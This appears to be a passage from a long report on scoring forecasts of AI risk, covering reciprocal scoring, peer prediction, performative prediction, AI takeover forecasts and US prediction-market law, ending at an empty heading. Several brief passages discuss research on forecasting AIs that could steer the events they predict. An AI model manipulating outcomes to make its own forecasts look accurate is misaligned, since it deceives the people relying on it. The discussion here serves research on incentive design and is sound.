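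The second explanation is harder to dismiss for human extinction from AI. Nobody has run a comparable before-and-after test on that question, and the XPT participants had strong views, little prospect of being scored on them and few near-term disagreements to settle. Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) found that experts whose political predictions failed tended to keep their beliefs, especially if they preferred simple theories and firm conclusions. But a forecaster is right to keep the same estimate after an uninformative answer, so the XPT cannot show how its participants would react to an informative one.

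Repeating the Active Site trial would be a much better test if the result were surprising. Half of the forecasters in the second survey expected between 6% and 7.5% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026, so a result of 25% would greatly surprise most of them, and they have said that it would roughly double their estimate of the risk. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and most of that would not rise with the number of AI models tested. If FRI told a random half of its forecasters the result before asking for their new estimates, and told the other half only after they had given theirs, it could separate the effect of the trial from that of everything else they had read that month.

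## Can forecasts be rewarded when the answer comes too late?

An organiser can pay people for predicting a laboratory trial as soon as the results arrive. Someone who forecasts events in 2100 may not live to see the answer, so a prize for being right gives them little reason to work hard now. With extinction, the organiser can pay only if humanity survives, which also distorts the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is p and states q. The chance of survival is 1 − p, and the Brier penalty in that case is q², so the expected penalty is

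(1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Promising to score the forecasts in 2100 would therefore encourage everyone to say that extinction is impossible.

Several methods avoid the wait by comparing forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome.

### Predicting another group's median

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that nobody can resolve in time. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and the organiser works out each group's median. Forecasters earn more the closer their answers are to the other group's median, measured by squared distance, so the organiser can pay them within days.

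A forecaster who thinks the risk of extinction is 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 2%, scores best by answering 2%. The method produces honest forecasts only if people expect the other group's median to match their own estimate.

Karger and colleagues use a simple model to show when this happens. Each forecaster researches the question and reaches an independent estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low and becomes more precise with effort. Forecasters know nothing else about the answer, so their best guess of what others will say is their own estimate. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their answer while everyone else keeps theirs. The model assumes the forecasters have no shared bias. If they all underestimated AI progress, for example, the method would reward them for making the same mistake.

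There can also be equilibria in which nobody does any research. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three say zero, or all three say 100 million, they win, and anyone who switched to 500 million would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues show that 500 million becomes the only equilibrium if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling and everyone believes careful researchers will reach the same number. That belief would be hard to justify for AI risk, because weeks of debate in FRI's adversarial collaboration hardly narrowed the disagreement.

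Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams would not help with an AI company's secret test results. An employee who had seen alarming results would expect to lose money by raising their forecast, because the other group could not know about the results.

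### What the experiments found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to compete for $100 prizes under different rules. One group could win by being accurate, another by coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a control group only by luck. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. The last column covers five points in each person's range of possible values, not just the middle one.

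| Participants | Middle forecast | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle forecasts, the people paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as those paid for accuracy (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the control group. Over the whole range, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03).

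This is good evidence that rewarding people for predicting a skilled panel's forecasts can motivate them as well as rewarding them for predicting events. But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so participants had good reason to expect them to try to be accurate. With a question about extinction, neither group's pay would depend on what happened.

The other study was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill as things stood and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected masks combined with a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000.

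The teams agreed with each other but greatly underestimated deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The policy estimates are harder to check. Later research supported the forecasters' estimate that banning large gatherings had little effect, but several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had considered those the most effective single policy. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the average difference was only about 15%.

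### Insight or conformity

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in its 2022 tournament, the XPT. It found that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood more of the arguments and judged the risks better as a result.

They may also have assumed that other people thought as they did, and happened to be right. The median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. Someone who believed 1% and assumed that everyone else was similar would have been within about two percentage points of both medians, while someone who believed 20% and assumed the same would have missed both by at least 17 points. The first person would have been more accurate without having any more insight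 into AI or other people. In a tournament where most participants were very worried, the same assumption would have made the most worried people look like the best judges.

Two XPT results from the previous section fit this explanation. Karger and colleagues reported that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between low risk estimates and accuracy on the resolved questions. There should be a link if people who predict others' views well also predict events well.

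In their 2022 proposal for forecasting existential risk, Karger and colleagues called scores based on other people's judgments a "silver standard". They recommended trusting these scores only when they reduced random variation or bias, or helped predict real events. They also proposed pairing each long-run question with one about the other team's forecast, so that participants could get feedback within days. This feedback would show forecasters how well they understood their peers, who could still be wrong about extinction.

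### Rewarding honest reports

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards people for reporting private evidence truthfully. Suppose two inspectors separately test an AI model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model fails each test 80% of the time, and a safe one fails 20% of the time. The chance that an inspector sees a failure is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%. An inspector who sees a failure should raise the chance of danger to 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%. The chance that the other inspector also sees a failure is then 0.308 × 0.80 + 0.692 × 0.20, or about 38%. If the first inspector sees a pass instead, the chance that the other sees a failure is about 22%.

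If the organiser paid the inspectors for agreeing, an inspector who saw a failure would report a pass, because the other inspector probably saw a pass. Under peer prediction, the organiser instead treats a report of "fail" as a 38% forecast that the other inspector will report a failure, and a report of "pass" as a 22% forecast, then gives the forecast a Brier score. An inspector who saw a failure believes the chance is 38%, so reporting it honestly gives a lower expected penalty, 0.237 instead of 0.265.

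The method requires the organiser and both inspectors to agree on every number in the calculation, including the 10% chance of danger. Experts on AI risk disagree most about that kind of number. The inspectors could also agree to report a pass whatever they saw. Each would then get a penalty of 0.047, much lower than the average of 0.187 for honest reports. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) explains that most remedies for this problem rely on asking many similar questions and looking for patterns in the answers. An organiser who wants one forecast of extinction has no such set of questions.

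The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the organiser to know the starting probabilities. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. In a basic version, someone who gives answer k receives

log(x_k ÷ y_k) + Σ x_j log(p_j ÷ x_j)

Here x_k is the share of people who gave that answer, and y_k is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum covers all possible answers, and p_j is the person's prediction of the share giving answer j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people expected. The sum penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero if they are exactly right.

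Suppose an organiser asks whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5%. Everyone predicts that 20% of people will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes get log(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41 from the first term, and those who said no get log(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.13. Everyone loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction.

The scoring rewards honesty because people can treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than others predict, and so expects to score highest by reporting it. For this to work, people must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and those who hold the same opinion must draw the same conclusion from it. Prelec's original method also needs a large crowd. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which it made people more honest in online surveys. Honest people can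 still be wrong, and the scores in this example would be the same whether the true risk was 1% or 50%.

### A market settled by its last trader

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that can pay traders without ever learning the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability once. After each report, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one. If the forecast was a before a trader arrived, the trader changed it to b and the final forecast is r, the payment is

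r log(b ÷ a) + (1 − r) log[(1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)]

Suppose a trader raises the forecast of extinction from 4% to 6%. If the final forecast is 8%, the trader gains 0.013, and if it is 4%, the trader loses 0.004. An organiser could run the same market with contracts. A contract on extinction would pay 8 cents if the final forecast was 8%.

The final trader needs to know much more than any trader whose pay depends on the final trader's forecast. Otherwise, traders could gain by misleading whoever came next. In one example, the forecast starts at 50%, and the first trader has private evidence that will move it to either 49% or 99%. The evidence supports 49%, but the next trader knows almost nothing and will believe whatever the first one reports. If the organiser scores the first trader on agreement with the next, an honest report of 49% scores −0.693 and a false report of 99% scores about −0.055,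 because matching forecasts score better when they are confident.

If enough people trade after someone lies, their evidence outweighs the lie. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, if each person's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, 21 later traders are enough to guarantee that nobody can expect to move the final forecast more than one percentage point from their own honest estimate. If the evidence points the right way 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. A one-point shift would still matter a great deal for a risk of around 4%.

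Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that traders are rational, start with the same beliefs and have independent evidence, so that one person's errors don't help predict another's. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see the same test results, so the last trader might know little more than the first. Traders could also all repeat the opening forecast. They would earn nothing, which makes honesty more attractive but does not rule this out. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to find out whether the market would work in practice. Experiments with other forms of peer prediction have had mixed results.

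*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of letting ordinary prediction markets settle at their own final prices, because traders would be speculating on a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers settled one market this way when the scientific replications it covered took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so its accuracy is not evidence that the method works. Srinivasan and colleagues' market limits speculation by letting each person trade only once and closing at a random time, but its payments still depend entirely on what the last trader believes.

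### A share of votes or a probability

A dispute in late 2025 showed how easily people can confuse a prediction about opinions with a prediction about events. In the first survey of its expert panel, LEAP, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked respondents what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. FRI initially reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario.

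A reader objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Tom is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both expect an average share of 23%, but only Priya thinks most of the panel might choose "rapid", and she puts the chance of that at 23%. If she had given the most likely share instead of the average, she would have answered 0%.

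An FRI researcher replied that the format let FRI reward forecasts on a question with no objective answer, and cited reciprocal scoring as similar work. By early December, FRI had corrected its report and public announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

FRI could have got a real probability by asking for the chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid". But the answer would still have depended on how panellists interpreted the scenario descriptions. In 2025, some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while the reader who objected thought it described AI at or near human level.

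## What happens when a warning prevents what it predicts?

Scoring rules normally assume that publishing a forecast does not change the event it describes, but people who warn about AI usually hope their warnings will change it. Suppose a respected panel puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a national power grid within a year at 30%, and the government responds with security work that cuts the chance to 5%. The year will probably pass without an attack, and the panel will seem to have raised a false alarm. A forecast that prompts action that makes it false is called self-defeating. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a forecast of a spreading disease may likewise look mistaken later, largely because health authorities acted on it.

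The wider pattern is the preparedness paradox: the better a precaution works, the less serious the danger looks afterwards.

### Two readings of the year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers in the late 1990s were at risk of reading 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted that power, transport and banking would fail together. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at about $300 billion, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites an estimate of up to $500 billion. When the date came, very little went wrong. The most serious failure reported in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

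Quiggin, an economist who had publicly doubted the Y2K danger in 1999, concludes that most of the money spent on preventing it was wasted. Italy's coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and many small businesses did nothing, yet none of them had serious trouble. He also thinks people could have known this in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur that year. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so there was little reason to expect many in 2000. He argues that fixing faults as they appeared would have been enough for most systems.

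The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had coordinated the American response, interpreted the same events differently. In surveys taken before the date, over 70% of companies said they had already had year 2000 faults, almost all of which they had fixed without the public noticing, so the lack of reports from small businesses did not prove that the bug was harmless. The council also suggested that unprepared countries depended less on computers or had benefited from American work. The Conversation's article similarly says that suppliers distributed software patches worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. Quiggin replies that Italy had computers everywhere, and that Australia could also have borrowed other countries' work if doing so was that effective.

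The countries that did little to prepare for Y2K are good evidence against the most extreme predictions and against the claim that every device needed checking. They are weaker evidence about the most important repairs. Italy did work on its critical systems, so its quiet New Year does not show what would have happened if everyone had left such systems alone. A warning of a global AI catastrophe would be even harder to judge afterwards, because the safeguards would have protected every country, leaving none for comparison.

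Quiggin also describes how incentives inside organisations favoured a full programme of repairs. People who advised one risked little, since they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, whereas anyone who advised waiting for faults to appear risked the blame for a serious failure. People who warn about AI can likewise credit their warnings if nothing goes wrong, whether or not the warnings did any good.

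### The best score for a wrong forecast

Suppose that publishing a forecast p changes the event's chance to

f(p) = 0.5(1 − p)

Suppose that if the forecaster publishes 0%, nobody acts and the event has a 50% chance, and that every 10 points added to the forecast lower that chance by 5 points. A forecaster who ignores this effect would publish 50%, and the chance would fall to 25%. The only forecast that is still correct after publication solves p = 0.5(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3.

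The Brier score does not reward that forecast. The expected penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + [1 − f(p)]p² = 0.5 − 1.5p + 2p²

The expected score is lowest at p = 0.375, when the event's true chance is 0.3125. A forecaster who understands how people will react therefore does best by publishing a figure that is 6.25 percentage points too high. That figure has an expected score of 0.219, compared with 0.222 for the correct forecast of 1/3.

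The exaggeration lowers the expected Brier penalty because it changes both of the parts described earlier: inaccuracy, (p − q)², and the event's own unpredictability, q(1 − q), where q now stands for the event's true chance. Forecasters normally have no control over the second part. Here, exaggerating the danger makes people act, which moves q further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. The inaccuracy part rises by 0.004, but the unpredictability part falls by 0.007.

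The distortion can be proportionally larger for small risks. If f(p) = 0.04 − 0.1p, the self-consistent forecast is about 3.6%, but the best-scoring one is 7.5%, more than twice the 3.25% chance that results from making it. Both examples assume a single forecaster who knows how much influence they have. One member of a large panel can barely move its median, so they have much less incentive to distort their forecast.

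### Research on performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Its examples include both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. In one self-fulfilling case, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues study what happens when someone keeps updating a model on the outcomes its own predictions produce. In the first example above, a forecaster who publishes 50% sees the event happen 25% of the time and switches to 25%. The event then happens 37.5% of the time, the next forecast produces 31.25%, and the forecasts converge to 1/3. Perdomo and colleagues call such an end point performatively stable, and they call the forecast with the lowest expected penalty, 37.5% here, performatively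 optimal. They prove that updating converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the penalty function meets certain mathematical conditions, but otherwise it may not. With f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 20% would alternate between 20% and 80% forever. A bank can learn by updating because it sees the outcomes of thousands of loans, but a forecaster can't learn this way about human extinction, which can happen only once.

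Sometimes no forecast can be correct because people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%. The example assumes that distancing always works and that there are always many cases without it. The true chance is therefore zero after any forecast above 50% and 100% after any other forecast.

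There can also be several correct forecasts for the same event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, after which readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. The bank's customers would much prefer 10%, but the AI could have a perfect record of accuracy without choosing it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) discusses more generally whether predictions that shape events and still look accurate are worth having.

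Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is wrong once published, and that under fairly mild assumptions this almost always happens. For yes-or-no questions, an organiser who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like. Such a rule is impractical because it might have to stake millions of dollars on accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

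Some remedies involve several forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction market prices come close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight. Hudson, a co-author, later proposed rewarding each forecaster for doing better than a rival. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), he proves that this zero-sum contest removes the incentive to influence which action a decision-maker takes, since a more predictable outcome helps both rivals equally. AI models trained this way in a simple simulated setting did not learn to steer events. These results concern forecasters' incentives, and a sincere warning can still look like a false alarm if it prevents the event it predicts.

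### How calm forecasters rise in the rankings

In the power grid example, suppose the true chance is 30% if nobody acts. One forecaster says 30% and another says 2%. The table shows their expected Brier penalties.

| Forecast | Nobody acts (true chance 30%) | Government acts (true chance 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.110 |
| 2% | 0.288 | 0.048 |

The first forecaster can expect a better score than the second if nobody acts, but a worse one if the government acts on the warning, even though the second badly underestimated the danger.

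An observer who started with equal confidence in the two forecasters and ignored the government's response would be 58% confident in the calm one after one quiet year (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.70)) and 84% confident after five successful warnings of this kind. A government that chose its advisers by their scores might then dismiss the sixth warning and face a 30% risk instead of a 5% one.

### Scoring a warning fairly

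The panel could instead publish two forecasts, 30% if the government does nothing and 5% if it adopts the security programme. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures under several pollution scenarios. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts restore a correct answer if the conditions cover every way publication affects the outcome. In their COVID-19 example, "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever officials decide. "If the government does nothing" may be too narrow a condition for the power grid, because electricity companies could read the warning and act on their own.

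If the government adopts the programme, the organiser can score only the 5% forecast. The panel then avoids an unfair penalty for its 30% forecast, but someone who had said 90% would avoid a penalty too. Scoring this way can also reward forecasters for lying about the option not chosen, as in the earlier example of solar and wind power. Dividing each score by the probability of the choice made would remove this incentive, but only if the decision-maker sometimes chose at random.

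Boeken and colleagues also propose a score that estimates inaccuracy separately from unpredictability. For n similar cases in which people took the same action, the estimate is

(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ (n − 1)

Suppose a forecaster expected serious security incidents after 30% of AI model releases with a certain safeguard, and 4 of 20 releases had one. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate is 0.01, and subtracting 0.0084 to correct for sampling variation gives a score of 0.0016. On average, a forecaster can't improve this score by making incidents easier to predict. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it could suit common AI incidents but not a single catastrophe.

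Sealing forecasts until the question resolves would stop them from affecting the outcome, but nobody would receive the warning. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a similar idea from research on AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions, in which the oracle predicts a world that its answer cannot influence. An organiser could publish most forecasts, seal a random few on less dangerous subjects, and rank forecasters only on the sealed ones. But governments might still act on warnings from elsewhere, and skill on the safer subjects might not carry over to the more dangerous ones. Organisers could also ask about periods too short for a new policy to have much effect, as some COVID-19 forecasters have done. Such questions are easier to score but less useful for deciding what to do about a distant risk.

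Scoring only the warnings that nobody acted on can bias the result, because people do not ignore warnings at random. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 separate dangers a 30% chance each. Half of them really have a 50% chance and half have a 10% chance, so the forecasts are right on average. If officials can tell the two groups apart and act on the more likely half, only about 5 of the other 50 events will happen, and the forecaster will appear to have exaggerated the risk threefold.

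The panel could also forecast the government's response. If it thinks the government is 80% likely to act, its overall forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The organiser can score both the 80% and the 10%, and the panel's penalty for a quiet year falls from 0.09 to 0.01. Publishing the 10% alone could persuade the government it need not act, so the panel should publish all the figures.

Even then, a good score would not show that the panel was right about the value of acting. Two panels could agree on the overall 10% and disagree widely about how much the programme helps, like Nina and Omar in the earlier example. For a one-off danger, publishing the conditional forecasts and the expected response is still the best of these remedies, because it lets people see later which forecasts the events tested.

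### Recent AI warnings

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a forecast of this kind in November 2026. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the chance of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate as almost 50% over three years if AI companies don't take proactive steps.

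He was also trying to change the outcome by urging companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His forecast assumed full-speed development, so it will remain untested if the companies agree and no takeover happens by November 2027. Even if they refuse, one year without a takeover will be only weak evidence against it.

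A fuller forecast would include the risk with precautions and the chance that companies take them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the risk was 15% at full speed and 3% with precautions. An overall risk of 10% would then imply a 58% chance that companies go ahead at full speed. An organiser could score that 58% estimate within a year if the forecast defined "precautions" in advance.

AI Futures has scored the warning in its scenario *AI 2027* on events that should come before the danger. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions about test scores, company revenue, computing power and other measures with what happened, and finds that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario's rapid rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing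 for slower growth in computing power and research staff, AI Futures moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This method gives feedback years before anyone could score the warning itself, and a warning about AI takeover probably had little effect on test scores in 2025. But the method measures the speed of AI progress, so the group could be right about that and wrong about the danger. If companies later paused development because of forecasts like these, progress would fall further behind the scenario, and graders would need to distinguish the deliberate pause from a mistaken prediction about the technology.

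## Can markets on AI policy attract informed money, and are they legal?

A market can help choose an AI policy only if people who know something about the policy trade in it and the law allows them to. Traders have good reasons to avoid such markets, so most would be thin, with so little money changing hands that one modest trade could move the price a long way.

### Long waits, small risks and refunds

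Contracts on the most distant events pay out too late to reward informed traders much. At 4% interest, a dollar due in 2100, 74 years from now, is worth about 5.5 cents today (1 ÷ 1.04⁷⁴). A trader who finds that a contract on an event in 2100 is 10 cents too cheap has found a profit worth about half a cent today.

Tied-up money also distorts the prices of small risks, even over short periods. Suppose an AI incident has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and a contract on it trades at 4 cents. A trader who thinks this is too high can pay 96 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the incident does not happen. The trader expects to get back 99 cents, a return of about 3%, and would do better with a savings account at 4%. Nobody has a reason to correct the price until it reaches almost 5 cents. With a four-year deadline and the same 1% chance, the price could reach 15 cents,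 which an observer would read as a 15% risk even though every informed trader put it at 1%.

Fees make these errors larger. An exchange can reduce the errors by paying interest on money in open positions, as Kalshi, a leading US prediction market, began doing in 2024.

Refunds are another problem for decision markets. If a bill has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 95% chance that the exchange will cancel and refund all trades in the "passes" market. An analyst whose research would earn $10,000 if the bill passed can expect only $500, which is too little to justify a month of work. The problem is worst for radical bills, which are the least likely to pass and whose effects people understand least.

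Informed traders also need someone to trade with. Sports fans bet for fun and lose money to experts, but few people bet on AI testing laws for fun. Companies might trade to insure themselves. For example, an AI company could buy contracts that pay if Congress passes an expensive licensing law, but it may also be lobbying on the bill.

### The scale of sports betting

The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that sport accounts for more than 85% of trading on the US exchange Kalshi, leaving less than 15% for all other topics, including AI. It also reports that regulated exchanges listed about 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, compared with an average of five a year between 2006 and 2020.

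*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that customers traded about $6 billion in sports contracts through 1.55 million accounts in December 2025. At that rate, they traded as much every 24 seconds as the average for one MetaDAO decision, $54,000.

The busiest AI contracts on Kalshi and its blockchain-based rival Polymarket tend to be bets on which company's model will top a public ranking at the end of the month. These bets settle quickly, but the results would not help a legislator. The play-money site Manifold has about 1,000 daily users across all subjects, judging by the figures Abramovitch gave for its funding.

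### Paying traders for what they know

A sponsor can make research worthwhile by offering to trade with everyone and accepting a loss. Hanson designed a way to do this in 2003, called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A computer sets prices using a cost function:

C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

Here qᵢ is the number of contracts traders hold on outcome i, and each contract pays $1 if that outcome happens. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes it take more money to move the price. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C.

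With b = $1,000 and two outcomes, C starts at 1,000 × ln 2 = $693 and both prices start at 50 cents. A trader who thinks one outcome has a 60% chance buys 405 contracts on it, which raises its price to 60 cents and C to $916. The trader pays the increase in C, $223. If the outcome happens, the trader collects $405, a profit of $182, and otherwise loses the $223. If the 60% estimate is right, the trader's average profit is 0.6 × $182 − 0.4 × $223 = $20.

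When all n outcomes start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n, which is $693 here. The sponsor loses that much if traders push the winning contract to $1.

The trader's average profit equals b multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trader's forecast and the old price. FRI used the same divergence to calculate the value of information, so a subsidised market pays traders in proportion to how much they have learned, by FRI's measure. Traders earn almost nothing for discovering small changes to small risks. With b = $1,000, a trader who discovered that a bill would cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.8% could expect to earn 22 cents.

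### What a useful set would cost

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a foundation wants decision markets on ten AI bills, each with an even chance of passing. Traders bet on whether a leading AI company will have a serious security breach within four years, and every market opens at 20%. The foundation wants the expected profit to be $5,000 for an analyst who discovers that the true probability is 15%.

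In an ordinary market, b would have to be about $600,000. The exchange cancels half the trades, so b has to double to about $1.2 million. If a market opens at 20%, its sponsor can lose at most b ln(1 ÷ 0.20), or $1.9 million. Only one of each bill's two markets will count, so the foundation would have to set aside about $19 million for the ten bills. That is more than Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund gave out in all of 2025.

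The average cost would be much lower. If analysts made one such discovery in each of the 20 markets and trading closed when legislators voted, the foundation would pay out about $100,000. If trading stayed open for all four years, the first people to hear of a breach, or to see the deadline pass without one, could buy the winning contracts cheaply. The average cost would then be about $6 million, and most of it would go to people who read the news quickly.

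For bills with only a 5% chance of passing, b in the "passes" markets would have to be ten times as large, and the foundation would need to set aside about $190 million.

Even with a generous subsidy, the analyst would have to risk about $340,000 for an expected profit of $5,000 to move the price from 20% to 15% in the $1.2 million market. Few AI policy researchers could risk that much, and most who could would trade less and correct only part of the error. The foundation could instead pay 20 analysts $5,000 each for a report, at the same average cost. The market's advantage is that the foundation doesn't need to know in advance who is well informed, and people who trade on bad research lose their own money.

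Markets on simpler questions cost much less to fund. The foundation could open 50 markets on whether particular AI bills will pass, with b = $10,000 and a starting price of 50%, and lose at most about $350,000. Companies and campaigners could learn from these markets which laws to expect, but not which laws would reduce the risk.

### Does play money work as well?

Play-money markets cost little to run and mostly avoid gambling law. In 2004, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues compared a real-money site with a play-money one on the same 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. In 2006, Rosenbloom and Notz found that real-money prices were significantly more accurate on subjects other than sport.

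The second result is more relevant to AI policy. Anyone can look up a football team's record and injuries, but estimating the effect of an AI law takes original work. Reputation can motivate that work, as it does for many forecasters on Manifold and Metaculus. But people with nothing to lose may be careless, which could help explain the poor forecasts in Optimism's trial.

### What US law allows

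The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts in the United States as derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Since 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act has let the CFTC block an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, anything illegal under federal or state law, or a similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule.

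The CFTC has changed how it uses this power. A 2011 rule banned every contract in the listed categories, although the agency still considered each contract separately. It later stopped Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress because it considered betting on an election a form of gaming. A federal court rejected this reasoning in 2024, holding that the event a contract covers must relate to a listed activity. The CFTC dropped its appeal the following year under new leadership. In June 2026, the agency proposed a replacement for the 2011 rule in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*.

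The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4. Under the rule, a contract comes under review only if its payout depends on an event in one of the listed activities. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency must start a review within 10 days of the contract's listing and has until day 90 to issue an order. If it issues none, the contract can stay. The CFTC expects to block the overwhelming majority of contracts that pay out directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

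The table gives a likely reading of the new rule for five AI questions.

| Question | What decides the payout | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Will Congress require outside tests of new AI models by 2028? | A vote in Congress | Exchanges can probably list it |
| Will a leading AI company pause training for six months? | A company's decision | Exchanges can probably list it, but staff could exploit inside knowledge |
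| Will thieves steal a leading model's weights? | A crime | The CFTC may block it |
| Will terrorists use AI to kill 1,000 people? | Terrorism | The CFTC will almost certainly block it |
| Will an accident caused by AI kill 1,000 people? | An accident, unless someone also broke the law | Unclear |

Traders could therefore bet on whether an AI safety bill will pass, but often could not bet on the disaster it is meant to prevent. A decision market needs bets on both. It could instead use a milder outcome, such as the number of AI incidents companies report, although a good testing law might increase that number.

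The CFTC views contracts about legislation more favorably. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June proposal described contracts on the timing or content of new laws as something that could protect businesses better than existing investments.

### The fight with the states

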